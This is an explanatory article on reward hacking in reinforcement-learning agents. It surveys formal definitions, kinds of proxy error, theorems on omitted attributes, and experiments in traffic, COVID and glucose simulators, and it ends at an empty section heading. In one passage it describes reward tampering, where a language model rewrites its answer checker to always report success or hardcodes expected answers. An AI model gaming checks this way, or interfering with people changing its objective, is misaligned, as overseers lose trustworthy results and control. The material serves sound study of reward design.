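# How the Choice and Weighting of Measures Affect Reward Hacking in Learned Agents

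## What does it mean for a learned agent to game a measured reward?

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, happens when a computer program trained to earn a high score earns it without doing the job its designers intended. It occurs mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and gradually comes to favor the actions that earn more reward. The environment may be a simulated robot arm, a video game, a road network or a conversation with a user.

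The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that takes the current state of the environment and gives an action or, more often, a probability for each available action. Researchers judge a policy π by its expected return, J(π), which is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards discounted. Training searches for policies with a higher return, without reference to the purpose behind the reward. If two policies earn the same return, nothing in the training objective favours either, even if only one does the intended job.

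For most practical tasks nobody has a single ready-made number to use as the reward. Designing one for a self-driving car, to take an example from Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, means covering arrival time, passenger comfort and compliance with traffic laws, and balancing them against each other. A common approach is to score each outcome separately and add the scores up:

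R = w1·r1 + w2·r2 + ... + wK·rK

Each r is a measure, meaning one outcome that someone scores. Each w is the weight on that measure, and R is the aggregate reward the agent trains on. Suppose the car earns 1 for every minute it saves and loses 3 for every hard stop. Braking hard once then increases its total reward if that saves more than three minutes. The weights set this trade-off even if the designer never considered it.

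Some measures are direct readings, such as a speed or a count of passed tests, while others are predictions of human judgement. Nobody can write a formula for a good summary of an article, so developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, or their choices between pairs of outputs, and fit a second model, called a learned reward model, to predict those judgements. Training a language model against this reward model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The reward model is fitted only to the kind of output that people rated, usually output from the policy before RLHF, and Laidlaw and colleagues note that learned rewards often generalise badly beyond such data.

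Developers therefore track how far training has moved the policy. They usually measure this with the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average, over the actions the trained policy chooses, of the logarithm of each action's new probability divided by its old one. If the starting policy gave two replies a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). If the probabilities had not changed, it would be 0. RLHF commonly subtracts a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reward, to keep the policy near its starting point. The divergence measures how much the choice of actions has changed, but not whether the change was for the better. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that the usual form compares only action probabilities, and so misses the situations those actions lead to.

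The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. The proxy reward stands in for it during training. For example, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) describes a recommender system whose engineers care about users' well-being but use clicks or watch time because well-being is hard to measure. Because the proxy and the true objective can differ, an agent can game the specification. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines this as behaviour that satisfies "the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome".

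Most of the reinforcement learning literature calls this "reward hacking", though the term is used inconsistently. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), a preprint, introduces "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms, then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking.

### The block-stacking robot

The best-known case comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, in which Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) tried to train a simulated three-fingered arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. The obvious reward is 1 when the bricks are stacked and 0 otherwise. When both bricks started on the table, the arm learned nothing from this reward, because random movements almost never produce a stack and the agent had no success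 to learn from.

The researchers then added rewards for partial progress, a technique called reward shaping. Their published scheme gives 0.125 for bringing the fingers close to the first brick, 0.25 for having that brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1.00 for a finished stack. The 0.25 reward was meant to encourage grasping, because Popov and colleagues assumed in their description of the reward that a brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it.

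One version of the reward for a brick-stacking task measured the brick's height at the wrong point, which Krakovna and colleagues identify as its bottom face. The agent flipped the brick over, which put that face on top, and received the reward for grasping without stacking the brick.

According to Krakovna, the robot received a fixed reward for getting the brick's bottom face above 3 cm, although the DeepMind post reads as though the reward grew with height. Krakovna explained this in the comments on the Alignment Forum copy of the post, where a reader had asked why the robot did not put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised its bottom face even higher. Extra height added no reward, so the easiest way to clear 3 cm was as good as any other.

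Flipping was probably not the best the agent could do under the faulty reward. If the faulty version used the published amounts, a stacked brick still gave the agent four times as much reward per time step as a flipped one. Flipping was much easier to discover by chance. The arm was capable of stacking, and the finished policies did so in 95.5% of 1,000 trials. Popov and colleagues also report a similar failure, in which the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

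The experiment also shows how gaming differs from incompetence. Neither the agent trained on the stacking reward alone nor the agent that flipped the brick built a stack. The first was simply incompetent and earned no reward, while the second scored well on one of its measures. An observer who saw only the table, and not the scores, could not have told the two apart. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a post that collects cases of gaming, reserves the term for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions", though it acknowledges that the category is somewhat vague.

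### Two policies and four numbers

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, put forward what they describe as the first formal definition. Take a proxy reward with return J1, a true reward with return J2, an environment, and a set of policies that the agent might adopt. The two rewards form a hackable pair if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

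J1(π) < J1(π′) and J2(π) > J2(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

One example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values cleaning the three rooms equally, at 1 each, but the reward counts only the attic.

| Policy | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
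| Clean the bedroom and the kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Clean the attic only | 1 | 1 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward by one point and lowers the true reward by one, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the proxy had counted the attic and the bedroom and left out only the kitchen, no two cleaning plans would have produced such a reversal.

The definition makes no assumption about how training moves between policies or whether it ever reaches the best one. It therefore fits the flipped brick, which was likely a hack without being the optimum. The definition is also strict, because two rewards fail it if they rank even one pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set includes all stochastic policies, two rewards can avoid this only if they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks no policy above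 another. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a preprint that restates the result, adds that exceptions always exist when the set is finite, under a mild condition on the policies.

A pair can also be hackable without the agent doing any damage. The robot that cleans only the attic still leaves the house better than it would be with no robot. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a preprint by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), argues that much theory compares agents with the best possible outcome and so cannot separate a mediocre agent from a harmful one. It counts an agent as harmful if the designer would get more value by deploying no agent.

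Laidlaw and colleagues define hacking differently, starting from the idea that designers choose a proxy because it looks sensible for ordinary behaviour. Average speed, for instance, is a fair stand-in for good traffic flow because in normal human driving higher speeds go with shorter commutes. They therefore require the proxy to correlate positively with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy visits, and they say that hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy yields less true reward than the base policy earned. The correlation requirement rules out cases such as a proxy equal to the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising it would lower true performance, but nobody would call that hacking, since it was never a plausible proxy.

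This second definition is closer to how people use the word, and later work has adopted it, including the preprint *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Whether a behavior counts as hacking under it depends on the starting point. Judged by the threshold alone, the attic-only robot has hacked its reward if it used to clean two rooms, but has improved if it used to stand idle. The definition of Skalse and colleagues needs no starting point and is better for asking whether a reward *could* go wrong, but deciding whether a particular training run did go wrong seems to require a baseline.

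### Three ways for a proxy to be wrong

Neither definition explains where the gap between proxy and true objective comes from. Pan and colleagues built nine flawed rewards for simulated tasks. They sort the errors in such rewards into three kinds and illustrate each with an example from road traffic.

- **Misweighting.** The proxy has the right measures and gives them the wrong relative importance. Suppose a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, the latter to limit carbon emissions. A reward that includes both but puts too little weight on acceleration lets a policy buy shorter trips with more emissions than the city would accept.
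- **Wrong measure.** The proxy captures the goal through a different quantity from the one that matters; Pan and colleagues call this an "ontological" error. Congestion could mean long commutes or low average speed. The two usually go together, but they come apart if a few cars stand still so that many others can drive faster.
- **Scope error.** The proxy measures the right thing over too small a part of the world or of time. A city that finds it too costly to monitor every road might measure speed only on its highways. A policy can then score well by pushing congestion onto local streets.

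In the weighted sum, misweighting is a mistake in a w, a wrong measure is a mistake in an r, and a scope error is a mistake about where or when to compute an r. The flipped brick was a case of a wrong measure, because the reward used the height of one face as a proxy for grasping, and no change in weight would have made that height measure grasping.

The categories are not entirely distinct. One of the nine rewards, for a simulated epidemic, omits the political cost of restrictions. Pan and colleagues classify this as an ontological error, but one could equally describe it as giving that cost a weight of zero.

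### Tampering, and cheating outside training

The flipping robot exploited what its reward measured without changing how the reward was calculated. An agent might instead interfere with the calculation itself, which researchers call reward tampering. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a very advanced system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) describe a simpler case in *RH-Detect*, a preprint that merges eleven datasets of reward hacking. A language model with access to the file that checks its answers to a number puzzle replaces the checking function with one that always reports success. They contrast this with a model that should write a program for grouping documents but instead writes in the expected groups by hand. In that second case, the grader still works as built, but it passes an answer that doesn't solve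 the problem.

Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking and doubt that it can be precisely separated from other cases, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other act with visible effects. The distinction is still useful for someone choosing measures and weights, because better weights may remove the incentive to flip a brick but do little about an agent that can rewrite the weighted sum.

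With language models, the term has broadened further. Quan and colleagues apply "reward hacking" to any behaviour that satisfies an evaluation signal without fulfilling the task, including behaviour outside training, where the model receives no reward. *confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes separate names. It uses "misspecified-reward exploitation" when training rewarded something the developers did not want, and "task gaming" when a model cheats on a task set in a prompt, for example by satisfying the test cases but not the request. The first often produces the second, but the post argues that each can occur alone. A reward that favours flattery teaches a model to flatter without teaching it to cheat on tasks, and a model can learn to cheat from documents about reward hacking, without any faulty reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns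 for a similar reason against combining such mechanisms into a single rate of reward hacking. Cheating on a test is therefore not, by itself, evidence that anyone chose or weighted the model's training measures badly.

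## What happens to the outcomes a reward leaves out?

A designer can rarely put everything that matters into a reward, because some outcomes cost too much to measure and others have no usable measure. The robot that earned its reward from the attic alone neglected two rooms, but one example can't show how bad such neglect can get or whether it is inevitable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied both questions with a mathematical model of an agent that optimises an incomplete reward in a world of limited resources. They found conditions under which the designer always ends up worse off than before the agent acted.

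### A model with missing attributes

The model describes the world by L attributes that the designer cares about. The designer's utility (the true objective) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The agent receives a proxy that depends on only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and rises with each of them.

Resources are limited, so some combinations of attributes are impossible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this with a constraint function that increases with every attribute and must stay at or below zero. Lowering any attribute therefore leaves more room to raise another. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

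The agent starts from some initial state and changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states. The model does not specify the agent's route and assumes only that the agent eventually raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows, or keeps raising it if there is no maximum.

According to Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every unnamed attribute is at its minimum there. Suppose the agent has settled while an unnamed attribute is still above its minimum. The agent could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resources to raise a named one. This would increase the proxy, so the proxy wasn't at its maximum, which contradicts the assumption that the agent had settled. The agent lowers the unnamed attributes because they take up resources and earn no reward, so the argument doesn't require it to have anything against them.

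Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the final state is not necessarily bad, because the designer may gain more from the attributes the reward includes than they lose on those it leaves out.

### A recommender system in numbers

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. The sum of the squares, A² + B² + C² + D², is capped at 100 to represent users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose A + B as the proxy.

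Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell imagine that the site begins with a chronological or random feed, so its diversity and well-being are high. Suppose it starts at A = 1, B = 1, C = 7 and D = 7, that no attribute can go below 0, and that the agent raises A and B by equal amounts and, to do so, lowers C and D by equal amounts.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
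| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest utility | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Utility back at its starting value | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout, while utility rises and then falls, because each outcome uses an amount of budget equal to its square. At the start, raising A from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units in the budget, which the agent can free by lowering C from 7 to about 6.8. The designers gain 1 and lose 0.2. Near the end, lowering C from 1 to 0 frees a single unit, which raises A from 7 to only 7.07. The designers now lose 1 and gain 0.07, but the proxy still rises.

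Changing the weights doesn't help. With the proxy 2A + B, the agent ends at A = 8.94 and B = 4.47, with C and D again at zero, and utility is 13.4. No weighting of A and B can give a final utility above 14.1, because that is the largest value A + B can have within the budget, and equal weights already reach it. Measuring a different pair doesn't help either. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot every pair of attributes the designers could have chosen, and in each case utility eventually falls below its starting value. A cap on how much A and B can add to the reward would stop the agent earlier, and a later section covers that version.

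### When is a large loss certain?

Utility falls modestly in this example, from 16 to 14.1. But for any level of utility u, however low, Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below u.

One condition is that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a bounded set (strictly, a compact one). A large enough change to the world in any direction then leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u. The other condition is that at least one attribute left out of the reward has a low enough minimum. How low depends on u, so guaranteeing a very large loss requires a very low minimum.

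The proof extends the argument for Theorem 1. Because the acceptable states form a bounded set, one of them has the highest proxy value. From that state, the agent can raise the proxy further by lowering an unnamed attribute and raising a named one. The new state can't be acceptable, because its proxy value is higher than that of any acceptable state. An agent that keeps pushing the proxy towards its limit therefore has to leave the acceptable states. If the proxy approaches its limit steadily, utility drops below u and stays there. If the proxy fluctuates, the theorem guarantees only that utility repeatedly drops to u or below.

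The boundedness condition is also necessary. If it fails for some u, there is an incomplete proxy and a route the agent could take on which utility keeps returning to at least u. The condition fails, for example, when the budget limits the plain sum, so that A + B + C + D can be at most 16. Moving one unit from C to A then doesn't change the designers' utility. The agent could take A to 1,000 and C to nearly −1,000, and utility would still be 16.

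This case differs from the recommender in how the value of a trade changes as the agent repeats it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the utility gained by raising it slightly, divided by the resources this uses. With a budget on the squares, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, that is 0.5 for revenue and about 0.07 for diversity, so shifting resources to revenue is a good trade. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1, and any further shift is a bad trade. With a budget on the plain sum, sensitivity is the same everywhere, so no trade becomes bad as the agent repeats it.

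The boundedness condition holds if, as an attribute grows, its sensitivity never increases and shrinks towards zero, if utility and the constraint are each sums of separate terms for each attribute, and if the resources needed to raise an attribute never become negligible. The condition can also hold when these requirements are not met. Diminishing returns of this kind are common, which is probably the best reason to take the theorem seriously outside the model.

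### How much depends on the assumptions

The damage in the example is limited because attributes can't fall below zero. Suppose the designers also find a way to measure diversity and use A + B + C as the proxy. The agent then ends with about 5.8 on each of those three attributes and no well-being, for a utility of 17.3. This is less than the possible 20 but more than the original 16, so the designers gain even though the reward is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the recommender as an instance of Theorem 2, but the sum of squares fits their model only while attributes are positive. Below zero, lowering an attribute further uses up budget, whereas the model requires it to free some. A large loss is guaranteed only if an attribute can get very bad while still freeing resources. Whether a real attribute can do so has to be judged case by case. For example, a feed's variety can't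 fall below one post repeated forever, but its readers' well-being could fall much further.

The model also keeps resources fixed. If the agent's work raised the limit on the sum of squares from 100 to anything above 128, the designers would end up with a utility above 16 even with diversity and well-being at zero. They might then be satisfied with the agent and overlook that it had neglected both, although a limit of 128 would have allowed a utility of 22.6.

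Another assumption is that attributes always compete. In practice they sometimes support each other. For example, readers who feel good about a site may come back and see more advertisements. An agent that optimises revenue then has a reason to protect readers' well-being, at least until improving it further no longer increases revenue.

The assumption of complete optimisation may be the least realistic. In the table, utility falls below its starting value only after the proxy has made about 99% of its total gain, so a weaker agent, or one switched off in time, would have left the designers better off than when they started. The 99% figure is specific to this example and is not a safe margin for real systems. A later section covers how true reward changes with optimisation in those systems.

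Even if all these assumptions hold, omission is only one way for a proxy to be incomplete. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, a preprint by Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), reports an objection along these lines from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). Designers might use a proxy that responds to every attribute but is simpler than their real values, and the model doesn't cover such proxies.

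Cross and colleagues then study proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. The Pareto frontier is the set of states from which no attribute can rise unless another falls. They show that if a state on the frontier has utility u, some proxy that includes every attribute leads a sufficiently strong optimiser to a utility of at most u. In the recommender example, the frontier includes (10, 0, 0, 0), where utility is 10, so a proxy that includes all four attributes can do worse than A + B, which includes two. The result requires a bounded set of feasible states, and it shows only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues say that estimating how likely training is to produce one would take further assumptions, which they don't make.

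### Paying people for what an employer can measure

Economists studied a version of this problem decades earlier. The preprint *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) relates reward design to the principal–agent problem, in which an employer sets incentives for a worker whose actions the employer can only partly observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom extended this problem to workers with several duties.

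One example is the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to spend less time on curiosity, creative thinking and students' writing and speaking, none of which the tests covered. Teachers have limited attention, and a bonus affects how they divide it as well as how hard they work.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus for this situation. If the test measures basic skills without error, their formula reduces to

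bonus rate = v1 − d·v2

Here v1 is the value of one more hour spent on basic skills, v2 is the value of one more hour of unmeasured teaching, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra hour on basic skills displaces. Say v1 is 3 and v2 is 4. If the two kinds of teaching don't affect each other, the best rate is 3. If each extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of unmeasured teaching, the best rate drops to 1, and if it displaces a full hour, the best rate is negative. The best bonus can therefore be small or zero even when the test is perfectly accurate. If the two kinds of teaching help each other, d is negative and the best rate is above 3. The formula therefore also covers mutually supporting attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's constraint rules out.

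With somewhat stronger assumptions, the best bonus is exactly zero. A client may be able to measure whether a builder finishes on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless if the unmeasured qualities get no attention, and that the builder finds an hour spent on them as burdensome as an hour spent on punctuality. Any bonus for punctuality then makes the builder attend only to punctuality, so a fixed fee is better, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

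Some evidence suggests that firms behave this way. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast-food chains, where franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically receive no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. They argue that a strong incentive to sell might lead a salaried manager to run down the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, but doesn't lead franchisees to do so because they own that value.

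A fixed wage is hard to copy in machine learning. It works for the builder because people will do some work without a bonus and will divide their effort as the client prefers. A reinforcement learning agent that earns the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from, like the robot arm that never stacked the bricks by chance. The nearest equivalent is perhaps the KL penalty in RLHF, which keeps the model close to its starting policy, the way it would behave without a bonus.

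Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss two other tools that carry over more easily to learned agents. An employer can restrict the activities that compete with the unmeasured task, which they recommend most where performance is hard to measure. An employer can also split the job, giving one worker the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest.

### Is any omission safe?

A designer might avoid these problems by choosing carefully which outcomes to leave out. The cleaning robot seemed to be an example, because a proxy that left out only the kitchen never ranked two cleaning plans in the wrong order.

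Skalse and colleagues also consider a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each room cleaned, ignoring differences in the rooms' value. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, this proxy is unhackable. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy is hackable because it favours cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, over cleaning the kitchen alone. As a rule of thumb, Skalse and colleagues suggest that a proxy can ignore details as long as the ignored details together matter less than any one detail it keeps.

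This works only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can act at random, the same pair of rewards can become hackable. In the earlier example, the true reward values each of the three rooms at 1, and the proxy omits the kitchen. A policy that always cleans only the kitchen has a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. A policy that cleans only the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a return of 0.5 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return and lowers the true return.

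This is an instance of the earlier theorem that two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank policies identically or one of them is constant, giving every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues mention only the constant case in their abstract, and *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a preprint, restates the theorem that way. Taken literally, this stronger version is false, because doubling a non-constant reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, so the original and doubled rewards are unhackable. The distinction matters little to a designer, since a proxy that ranks every policy correctly leaves out nothing that affects the ranking.

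The theorem holds because a policy's return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The return is the sum of these discounted counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. For the cleaning robot, the probabilities of cleaning each room can stand in for the counts. The true return is the sum of all three probabilities, and the proxy return is the sum of two of them.

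For a policy that cleans each room with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, raising the attic's probability by 0.1 and lowering the kitchen's by 0.2 increases the proxy return by 0.1 and decreases the true return by 0.1. More generally, each reward can be represented as an arrow in the space of visit counts, pointing in the direction in which return rises fastest. If two arrows point in different directions, some small step increases one return and decreases the other. A set of policies that allows small steps in every direction always allows such a step.

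Considering a smaller set of policies doesn't necessarily rule out reward hacking. A designer might care only about policies that come close to the best possible return, or only about nearly deterministic ones. Skalse and colleagues show that both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set, so the theorem still applies.

Finite sets of policies, such as the eight cleaning plans, are the exception. A designer could gradually lower the proxy's reward for cleaning the kitchen from 1. The pair stays unhackable down to 0, where the proxy gives the same reward whether or not the kitchen is cleaned. Below 0, the proxy ranks doing nothing above cleaning the kitchen, and the pair becomes hackable. With finitely many policies, the designer can stop before the first reversal. Learned policies usually assign probabilities to actions, though, so this exception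 is of little help in practice.

The theorem needs much weaker assumptions than Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, but resources can be unlimited and returns need not diminish. The theorem also establishes much less, since the reversal may be tiny and training may never encounter it. The definition of hackability includes reversals that nobody would worry about. A dishwashing robot that solved climate change would earn a low proxy return and a very high true one, which makes its reward hackable, but the robot will not find that policy while learning to wash dishes. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They conclude that preventing hacking requires limiting the available policies, controlling optimisation, or giving up on optimising rewards.

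### Freezing attributes and updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. The first restricts the agent to states in which every attribute the proxy leaves out keeps its initial value. The designer sets the proxy equal to true utility with those attributes fixed at their initial values. The proxy then equals true utility in every state the agent can reach, so any gain in the proxy is also a gain in utility.

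The restriction can leave the agent unable to improve anything. In the recommender example, keeping diversity and well-being at 7 uses 98 of the 100 units. Revenue and engagement quality are already as high as the remaining 2 units allow, so the agent does no harm but has no room to do good. The restriction is also hard to enforce, because the designer must stop the agent from affecting attributes that were left out for being too many to list or measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge this difficulty and note that early attempts to restrict the agent's effects limited changes to the world as a whole.

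The second remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, a person looks at the state of the world and keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the agent off. This alone does not guarantee any improvement, because in the worst case the agent destroys a great deal of an unnamed attribute for a tiny gain in a named one before anyone can react. The best result the person can guarantee is then a gain of zero, by switching the agent off immediately.

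Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume an *efficient* agent, which lowers unnamed attributes only as much as its gains in the named ones require. They also assume that utility and the constraint are smooth, and that trades never become more favourable as they continue. Under these assumptions, if the person names the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, every increase in the proxy within some distance of the current state also increases utility. The agent has to move slowly enough to stay within that distance until the next update, and the guarantee no longer holds once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

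By this rule, A + B was the right proxy at first because revenue and engagement quality had the highest sensitivities. It stopped being right at (5, 5, 5, 5), and the person should have switched the agent off there. To know that, they would have had to notice that a little more well-being was now worth as much as a little more revenue, even though well-being was the attribute they found hardest to measure. A designer who updates the proxy can therefore leave well-being out of the reward but still has to keep track of it.

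Combining the two remedies gives the strongest result. At each update, the person names the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and the agent leaves all the others unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best feasible state. The recommender reaches this state in two rounds if each round runs to completion. In the first, the person names revenue and diversity, both move to 5, and utility rises from 16 to 18. In the second, the person names engagement quality and well-being, which also move to 5, and utility reaches 20. This requires an agent that can leave the other attributes unchanged and a person who knows the sensitivities of all four. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also stress that any interactive scheme requires an agent that doesn't interfere when someone tries to change its proxy.

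## Does it matter which measure stands for a goal?

The theorems about omitted outcomes describe what a thorough optimiser would eventually do, but a designer can't use them to predict whether a particular flawed measure will cause trouble with the agents that people can train. Pan and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training policies of increasing size on each of their nine flawed rewards. Their networks were tiny by current standards, but the study remains the main controlled comparison between kinds of error.

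### Nine faulty rewards in four simulators

In the traffic simulator, the policy controls the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among others that follow a standard model of human driving. One road layout has an on-ramp joining a highway, and another narrows from four lanes to one. In the COVID simulator, which uses data from Austin, Texas, the policy receives each day's test results and raises, lowers or keeps the stage of social-distancing rules. In the glucose simulator, it sets an insulin dose every five minutes for a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

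Pan and colleagues trained each policy on the proxy and then scored it on the true reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. The table shows whether true reward fell as the networks grew, and whether the fall was a phase transition, Pan and colleagues' term for an abrupt fall with a visible change in behaviour.

| Kind of error | Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall? |
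|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Traffic | Too small a penalty on acceleration | No |
| Misweighting | Traffic | Too small a penalty on lane changes | Yes, abruptly |
| Misweighting | COVID | Too little weight on health | No |
| Misweighting | Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Wrong measure | Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Wrong measure | COVID | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
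| Wrong measure | Riverraid | Survival without shooting, in place of the game score | No |
| Wrong measure | Glucose | Health risk in place of cost | Yes, gradually |
| Scope error | Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |

True reward fell for three of the four wrong measures, one of the four misweightings, and the only scope error. Four of these five falls were abrupt, so a designer who extrapolated from tests on smaller networks would have had little warning.

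### How little nine cases can establish

These counts suggest that a wrong measure is more dangerous than a wrong weight, but they are far too small to establish it. Four of the eight rewards did harm, not counting the scope error. If the kind of error made no difference, chance alone would produce a split of three to one or wider in 34 of the 70 possible arrangements, or about half the time.

The counts also depend on how one classifies the rewards. Classifying the COVID reward's missing political cost as a misweighting changes the counts to two of five misweightings and two of three wrong measures.

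Whether a proxy counts as harmless depends on the experiment. The Riverraid misweighting counts as harmless because true reward didn't fall with larger networks. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer instead of using a larger network, true reward at first rose with the proxy reward, then fell as the proxy reward kept rising. If that counts as harm, three of five misweightings were harmful, nearly the same proportion as the two of three wrong measures.

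The table lists one of the traffic misweightings as harmless, which is doubtful too. To test detection methods, one author labelled policies as acceptable or problematic, including policies trained on one misweighting from each road layout, apparently the same two as in the table. The author judged 7 of 10 policies problematic for one misweighting and 9 of 12 for the other. These labels rank policies against each other, so they don't strictly contradict the table, but it is hard to call a reward safe when the person who built it judged most of the policies trained on it problematic.

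There is also no common scale for the size of an error. An experimenter can make a misweighting as mild or as severe as they like, so the three harmless ones may have been harmless only because their weights weren't very wrong. How each proxy failed is probably more useful to a designer than the counts.

### How the wrong measures failed

At the highway merge, the proxy and the true reward differ in a single measure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which reuses the simulator, lists the true reward as commute time, acceleration and the gap between cars, with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The proxy replaces commute time with speed and uses the same weights.

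Smaller policies merged the autonomous car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger policies stopped it on the ramp and left it there. Suppose 19 cars are on one kilometre of highway and one is on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone slows to 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20 and each trip takes 50 seconds. If it stops for good and the other 19 continue at 25, the average speed rises to 23.75 and their trips take 40 seconds, but the ramp car never finishes its trip.

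The two measures diverge because speed can't fall below zero. One stopped car in twenty can lower the average speed by no more than a twentieth, but its commute time grows for as long as it is stopped. If the highway cars gain more than that twentieth, blocking the ramp raises the average speed.

In the COVID case, the proxy included infections and the severity of restrictions but left out the political backlash to restrictions. Larger models tightened the rules earlier than smaller ones. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because the larger models imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, which Pan and colleagues assume would cause unrest.

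Whether this is gaming depends on whether public resentment belongs in the objective. The larger policies did well on health and the economy, and an epidemiologist might prefer them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* describes a version in which political cost has a weight of 10 in the true reward, the same as infections. The two measures may be on different scales, so equal weights don't imply equal importance, but political cost is still a large term to leave out.

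The glucose case raises the same difficulty. The proxy was a medical score for the risk of dangerously low blood sugar, and the true reward was the expected cost of treatment, including insulin and hospital visits, as a patient short of money might see it. Larger policies reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues priced insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350, so preventing one visit saves enough to buy about 4,200 units. At those prices, the larger policies' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented.

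Laidlaw and colleagues found that neither health risk nor cost could stand in for the other, but the outcome was much worse when cost was the proxy. Policies trained on health risk cost the patient money, though many people would still call that a good result. When the policy was trained on cost and scored on health risk, it tended to give slightly less insulin at each step, and the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range.

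In Riverraid, a wrong measure did no harm. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, which they call a "pacifist run", and took the game score as the true reward. The game awards points for destroying enemies, which this proxy discourages. The proxy still worked because the game also awards points for passing checkpoints, and larger networks flew better, survived much longer and passed more of them. Some agents, however, earned a high proxy reward without flying by exploiting a bug that holds the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation continues.

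Pan and colleagues also varied forms of capability other than network size. Finer control over acceleration in the traffic simulator left the proxy reward about the same and lowered the true reward. More COVID testing, which gives the policy better information, had a similar but smaller effect.

### Do the failures repeat?

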